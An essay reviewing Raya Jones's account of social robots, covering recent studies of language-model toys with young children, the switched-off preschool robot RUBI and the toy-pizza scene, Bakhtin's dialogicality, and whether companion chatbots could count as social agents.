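Jones wrote in 2018 that there was no direct evidence for or against robots in childcare. Researchers have since begun to study soft toys that hold open-ended conversations using the same kind of language model as a chatbot. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 children playing with one such toy, Gabbo. According to The Morning's *AI toys for young children need tighter rules, researchers warn* (2026), the children were between three and five, and the team had found only seven relevant earlier studies worldwide.

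Children hugged and kissed Gabbo. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it reminded the child to follow the guidelines. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and answered that it was a happy little bot. Another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, but it said it couldn't open it and changed the subject. The Sharkeys had predicted such replies, which respond to the child but miss the point. The exchange about the present also fits Jones's view that people imagine both sides of a relationship with a robot, because the child was pretending and the toy could not join in. But the study did not test whether the toy affected children's attachment to their parents.

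Older children seem harder to deceive. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with Gabbo and two similar toys over two sessions. The children asked the toys about their birthdays and favourite colours, as they might ask a new classmate. They became frustrated when the toys ignored them, and one boy complained that his "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". They then set the toys impossible sums and celebrated when the toys failed. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 76 children aged 7 to 9 design talking versions of their own toys. When a toy behaved unexpectedly, the children typically corrected it and retested it. However, adults were present in both studies, and most of the children were older than those the Sharkeys had in mind.

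Studies in homes have been short. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), children often bonded with a robot within a week, some of them strongly, and the researchers worried about how the children would feel when it left. *ELLA* (2026) reports vocabulary gains after a language-learning robot spent eight days with a small number of families, but did not compare the robot with other ways of teaching. The gains give a little support to "smarter" in Movellan's list, in a narrow sense, but none to "more sociable". *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), which studied a robot in autistic children's homes, warns that researchers who treat enjoyment as a sign of therapeutic value will easily overestimate the benefits. Jones made a similar point about children who love the robots at an exhibition.

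Jones's account of the marketing has held up well, since the Cambridge team found that companies widely sell these toys as learning companions or friends. But calling a toy a companion or friend no longer protects it from criticism, because the researchers object to the offer of friendship itself and want limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. Jones's complaint that few people assess such products from the child's point of view is also less true now that specialists in early childhood are testing them. None of these studies tested whether technologists' confidence misleads parents, or whether children need robot friends.

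The attachment argument is most serious for babies, but even then it relies on general knowledge of child development. Evers and Farisco, in *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children's Brain Development*, argue that infants need touch, smell and eye contact from a warm body, which current robots cannot provide. They would judge each robot by the type of care it gives, the context, and how much it is used, and they expect some uses, such as singing lullabies, to be harmless. In 2010 the commentator Carme Torras warned that an experiment too unethical for scientists to run should not be run uncontrolled in incautious customers' homes. Companies now sell talking toys for children as young as three.

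## The preschool robot RUBI and the book's reception

Jones also used the preschool project that Movellan helped to run as a test case for the idea that people imagine both sides of a relationship with a robot. *What makes a robot 'social'?*, the fullest freely available statement of the book's position, re-examines a short scene involving a robot called RUBI. An earlier article in the same journal, *Social Studies of Science*, had presented the robot as becoming a social agent in this scene. Jones thinks the robot's apparent social agency came entirely from the people in the room.

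### A toy pizza for a switched-off robot

RUBI was a plump robot about three feet tall, covered in bright yellow cloth, with a head, two arms and a touch screen. The University of California San Diego's Machine Perception Laboratory developed it in the mid-2000s and placed it in the university's preschool for six months, along with Sony's QRIO. In *When a robot is social*, Alač, Movellan and Tanaka (2011) describe how the team tried the robot out with toddlers at the preschool and then took it back to the laboratory to change it. Movellan and Tanaka had set up the project, so they were writing about their own robot.

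People hidden in a side room directed some of RUBI's behavior while watching the children through a one-way screen. Alač and colleagues never saw them reveal this at the end of a session.

In "give-and-take", one of RUBI's games, the screen showed a toy, the child put that toy in the robot's right hand, and a sensor there recognized it so that RUBI could say thank you. The children had done badly at this game the week before the scene. On the day of the scene, RUBI's batteries were too weak to run its computers, so the adults decided to rehearse the game without it.

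A teacher and a researcher, the project's principal investigator, sat on the floor showing plastic food to two girls, with RUBI behind the researcher. Greg, who had recently turned two, came in, watched, and glanced at the robot. He put his hands on the toy pizza the teacher was holding. When she asked whether he wanted it, he let go and looked at the robot again. She passed the pizza to the researcher. Greg grabbed it, ignored her prompt to say thank you, and stepped towards RUBI. The researcher leaned over and waved the robot's hand. Greg gave it the pizza, and the researcher said "Thank you!" in a high-pitched voice. The teacher thanked him too, although the two articles differ on which adult spoke first. For the rest of the session, the researcher kept moving RUBI while the children put toys in its hand.

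### Two readings of the scene

Alač and colleagues ask whether the researcher, the robot, or Greg, whose glances had prompted the researcher to act, was waving and talking. They answer that agency was spread across the group. Greg redirected everyone without saying an intelligible word, the adults adjusted to him, and they had all learned from earlier visits what to do with RUBI. On this view, turning the object into an agent was "not a metaphoric process", and the robot "is in fact social", though its social character extends beyond its own body.

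Jones replies that the change could have been entirely metaphorical. RUBI talked and moved only in make-believe. The pretence didn't give it a point of view, just as it didn't turn the toy pizza into a real one, which the teacher had just told the girls it wasn't. Jones also sees a contest for control, in which Greg seizes something the adults seem to value, the researcher regains control by becoming a puppet master, and the teacher keeps putting Greg's wishes into words for him. This reading infers a lot from a transcript, and Jones admits that it is hard to tell what was going on without hearing the voices or knowing whether Greg smiled. But the main objection, that the change could have been metaphorical, doesn't depend on this reading.

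The pizza comparison assumes that being social is like being edible. Some things are what they are because people treat them that way, as a banknote is money because people accept it. If being a social agent worked like that, the group could have made RUBI one for the length of a game. Jones has to deny this, on the grounds that a social agent needs a point of view, which other people's agreement can't supply. The two sides disagree about what "social agent" means, though they agree about almost everything that happened in the classroom.

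A second session bears on the dispute, though Jones doesn't discuss it. The roboticists wanted to see how toddlers would treat a robot if the adults didn't get involved. The researcher sat between two smaller, nearly identical robots and pretended to read a children's book. A hidden operator could make one robot move and giggle, while the other stayed still. A toddler pointed at a robot and said "Look", but the researcher kept looking at his book. The children soon began ignoring the robots too, glancing only briefly when one moved, and eventually left the room. The team found that by trying to be neutral, they had taught the children a game of ignoring.

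Alač and colleagues conclude that even a moving robot loses its social character when the people around it don't join in. This fits Jones's reading at least as well, because if the children lost interest once the adult withdrew, the adult had probably provided much of what made the robot worth addressing.

Neither session compared RUBI with a doll, and Jones points out that Greg could have done the same things with one. Alač and colleagues argue that RUBI differed from a puppet because the children had seen it move and respond on earlier visits. That is fair, but hidden operators had produced some of those responses. The article also discusses a study in which the robot dog AIBO eased loneliness in a nursing home as much as a living dog did. The roboticist Sara Kiesler suspected that the human visitor who brought AIBO might have caused the improvement, and suggested repeating the visits with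 a stuffed animal or a candy bar. Alač and colleagues object that people would behave differently around a candy bar, but that probable difference seems a good reason to make the comparison.

### Speed bumps and scripts

Jones reads the RUBI study against the background of actor-network theory, an approach in science and technology studies that counts a thing as an actor if it makes a difference to what happens. The sociologist Bruno Latour's example is the speed bump, or "sleeping policeman", which makes drivers slow down as a policeman would, although it looks nothing like one. Latour concludes that we shouldn't think of it as an inert object, because it takes part in enforcing the law.

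Jones accepts that RUBI was an agent in this sense, since it changed what people did. QRIO also changed what teachers taught, though it had no view about the lesson. When QRIO fell over, some children cried, and the roboticists advised the teachers to explain that the robot couldn't be damaged. The teachers told the children to be careful instead, because they didn't want them to learn that pushing each other over was acceptable.

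But having an effect is not enough to justify calling RUBI an "interlocutor", as Alač and colleagues do, because an interlocutor is someone who speaks. Voss (2021), in *More Than Machines?*, a study of how people come to describe robots as alive, describes the sociologist Werner Rammert's scale of agency. The lowest level requires only having effects, the next requires the ability to act differently, and the highest requires intentions. A speed bump and a switched-off robot both belong at the lowest level, whereas we normally expect an interlocutor to have intentions.

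According to Jones, the sociologist Martin Meister wants robots to have inner "frames and scripts", roughly a stored grasp of what kind of situation they are in and what usually happens next, so that they can recognize people's intentions and plan their own actions. This suits engineers, who can try to build such things. Jones sides with Alač against Meister because RUBI drew children and teachers into meaningful play without any frames or scripts. But the scene is weak evidence against Meister. It shows that people can play meaningfully around a thing with no inner workings, as they also do with dolls. Meister was asking what would make the robot itself social, and Jones doesn't think RUBI was social.

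### Having a voice

According to Jones, RUBI lacked dialogicality, the capacity to take a personal stance towards others and have them recognize it. Jones calls this a "voice" for short. The idea goes back to Mikhail Bakhtin, a Russian literary theorist who developed it in a book on Dostoevsky. "To live means to participate in dialogue", he wrote, in a passage that Jones quotes at the start of *Towards Dialogic Epistemology*. Bakhtin meant participating with one's whole body and deeds as well as with words.

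Later writers brought the idea into psychology and philosophy. The philosopher Charles Taylor argues that human beings inescapably live among ethical questions, and that each "I" gets its identity from the position it takes in dialogue with others. The psychotherapist Hubert Hermans sees the self as made up of several voices, which answer one another and the voices of other people. For example, someone making a decision might hear a parent's objection in their head.

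A two-year-old is still growing into this. When the teacher asks, "Greg wanted it?", she puts a wish into words and invites him to accept it as his own. He resists her by pulling his hand away, before he can say so. The adults also spoke for RUBI, but RUBI had no wishes, so they could not be wrong about them in the way the teacher could be wrong about Greg's.

Jones uses Gibson's notion of affordance, an action that something makes possible for a particular creature, to find where voices enter the scene. Some affordances depend only on bodies and surroundings. A road barrier and a fallen tree block a large animal equally well, and anyone physically able to do so can wave RUBI's movable hand. Other affordances depend on custom, such as playing make-believe with RUBI as one would with a doll, or letting the inedible plastic pizza stand for a real one.

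People's actions also create affordances for other people. When Greg looked at the robot, the researcher had a reason to wave its hand. The wave gave Greg someone to hand the pizza to, if only in pretence, and his gift gave the researcher something to say thank you for. Jones locates dialogicality in this chain, in which each action made the next possible.

This explains well how a robot without power could seem to take part. But Jones adds that the people's actions, not the artefacts, created the openings, a claim that is easy to defend only because RUBI was off. If a working RUBI had held out its hand unprompted, that movement would have given Greg much the same opening. Jones acknowledges that an autonomous robot's responses clearly matter, but the article doesn't analyse a scene with such a robot in the same detail.

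### Can anyone check Jones's criterion?

Jones proposes that a robot will be truly social "only if and when it autonomously and inescapably partakes in dialogical action". We can check whether a robot acts autonomously by looking for an operator, and this test excludes both RUBI in this scene and the android in the Austrian café. Whether it takes part "inescapably" is harder to check. The word echoes Taylor's view that people can't step outside ethical questions, but Jones doesn't say how we would recognize a machine in that position.

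Jones also distinguishes a conversation, which anyone can record and study, from the dialogical space between the speakers, which is "unobservable and unanalysable". If so, nobody could tell from outside whether a robot had entered that space. Miles faced the same difficulty with the flesh-and-blood machine.

Elsewhere in the article, Jones mentions signs we could observe if a robot entered our social world. People would care whether it liked them, feel rude if they didn't thank it, and take offence if it was rude to them. But these are all human reactions, and a good enough illusion could produce them. The article therefore contains two standards, and Jones needs the stricter one because a robot with no point of view could meet the looser one.

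The stricter standard comes close to assuming what it should prove. If a social agent must by definition have a voice, no observation of the switched-off RUBI could have counted as evidence that it was one, so the scene illustrates the definition without supporting it. The standard also concerns what a robot is like inside, which is awkward because Jones has just joined Alač in rejecting Meister's "internalist" proposal. Jones partly avoids the problem by leaving open whether the criterion could serve as a benchmark for engineers and claiming only that its absence from technologists' talk is significant in any case. The examples support that more modest claim fairly well. The definition isn't arbitrary either, since most people care about the difference between being thanked by someone and being thanked by a puppet.

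### From RUBI to chatbots

Jones's definition of a social robot requires a body, so applying the criterion to chatbots goes beyond the article. The only chatbot it mentions is ELIZA, an early program that people treated as a person. But chatbots are a much harder case for Jones than RUBI. According to *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), people use companion chatbots as friends, mentors and even lovers, and some attribute consciousness to AI.

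When RUBI said thank you, the voice was the researcher's. A chatbot built on a large language model composes its own replies without an operator, though its users may imagine a point of view behind them. It can disagree, ask a question or refuse a request. Jones's remark that robots have entered the dialogical space only in human imagination therefore needs at least some adjustment for chatbots, which seem to meet the "autonomously" half of the criterion.

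A defender of Jones could say that the voice is still human, because the model learned from people's writing and a company shaped its manner. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) ask where the human is in Replika, a popular companion chatbot. But learning words from others can't disqualify a speaker, since Greg was learning to say "thank you" in much the same way.

Jones's distinction between a conversation and a dialogical space gives a better defence. A transcript can show a chatbot taking a stance, but not whether anyone holds it. In *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, Sætra (2020) similarly distinguishes between perceiving a machine as a partner and the machine having the traits of a true partner. He argues that people already treat social robots as partners because our social responses are so easily triggered. He calls the robots parasitic because they exploit responses that evolved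 for other purposes.

The criterion therefore doesn't settle the case of chatbots. Someone who follows Jones may suspect that the user is alone in the dialogical space, but would need an argument about machine consciousness to show it. The case of RUBI didn't require one, because hardly anyone believes that a robot with flat batteries has a point of view.

Some philosophers treat conversations with chatbots as make-believe, much like interactive fiction. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) finds insights in this position but denies that it resolves the ethical concerns, which include emotional dependency, exploitation and delusion. The same caution applies to Jones's account of RUBI. Greg's game was presumably harmless, and the man working the robot's hand sat in plain view. But a person who confides in a chatbot every night may also be pretending at some level and could still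 come to depend on it.

It is also hard to know who is pretending. Voss cites a warning that someone who says a robot looks happy may mean only that a human with that expression would be happy. Researchers should have the same doubt about users who say a chatbot is conscious.

### Later work and reception

Jones's next publication on the subject, *Human-Robot Relationships* (2018), sounds more hopeful. According to its abstract, Jones uses a Ray Bradbury story about a robot grandmother to explore the bonds people may form with robots, and suggests that seeing the self as formed through relationships can help people adapt to them. This is a little surprising after an article that denied RUBI any voice, although people could benefit from understanding such a bond even if only one side feels it. In *Dialogicality and culture of psychology in a study of individuation* (2020), Jones returns to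 Jung and reads one of his case studies in terms of dialogue. That article is not about conversational AI, though Jones may have written about it elsewhere.

No published review of the book has turned up. Its PhilArchive entry lists no citations, but a single index can't show how widely people have read or used the book.

Veling studied the same problem in *Producing Humans* (2022), an anthropology thesis based on three and a half years of visits to robotics laboratories and field sites in Ireland, Britain and the United States. Veling found many ways in which the boundary between humans and robots blurs, but also "an enduring asymmetry" between them, and argues that scholars who concentrate on the blurring neglect the living body. Jones also criticises scholars who lose sight of the person, but for Jones the dividing line is having a voice. Veling's emphasis on the living body counts against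 any future machine that isn't alive, whereas Jones's criterion would admit one that really had a point of view, if anyone could establish that it did.
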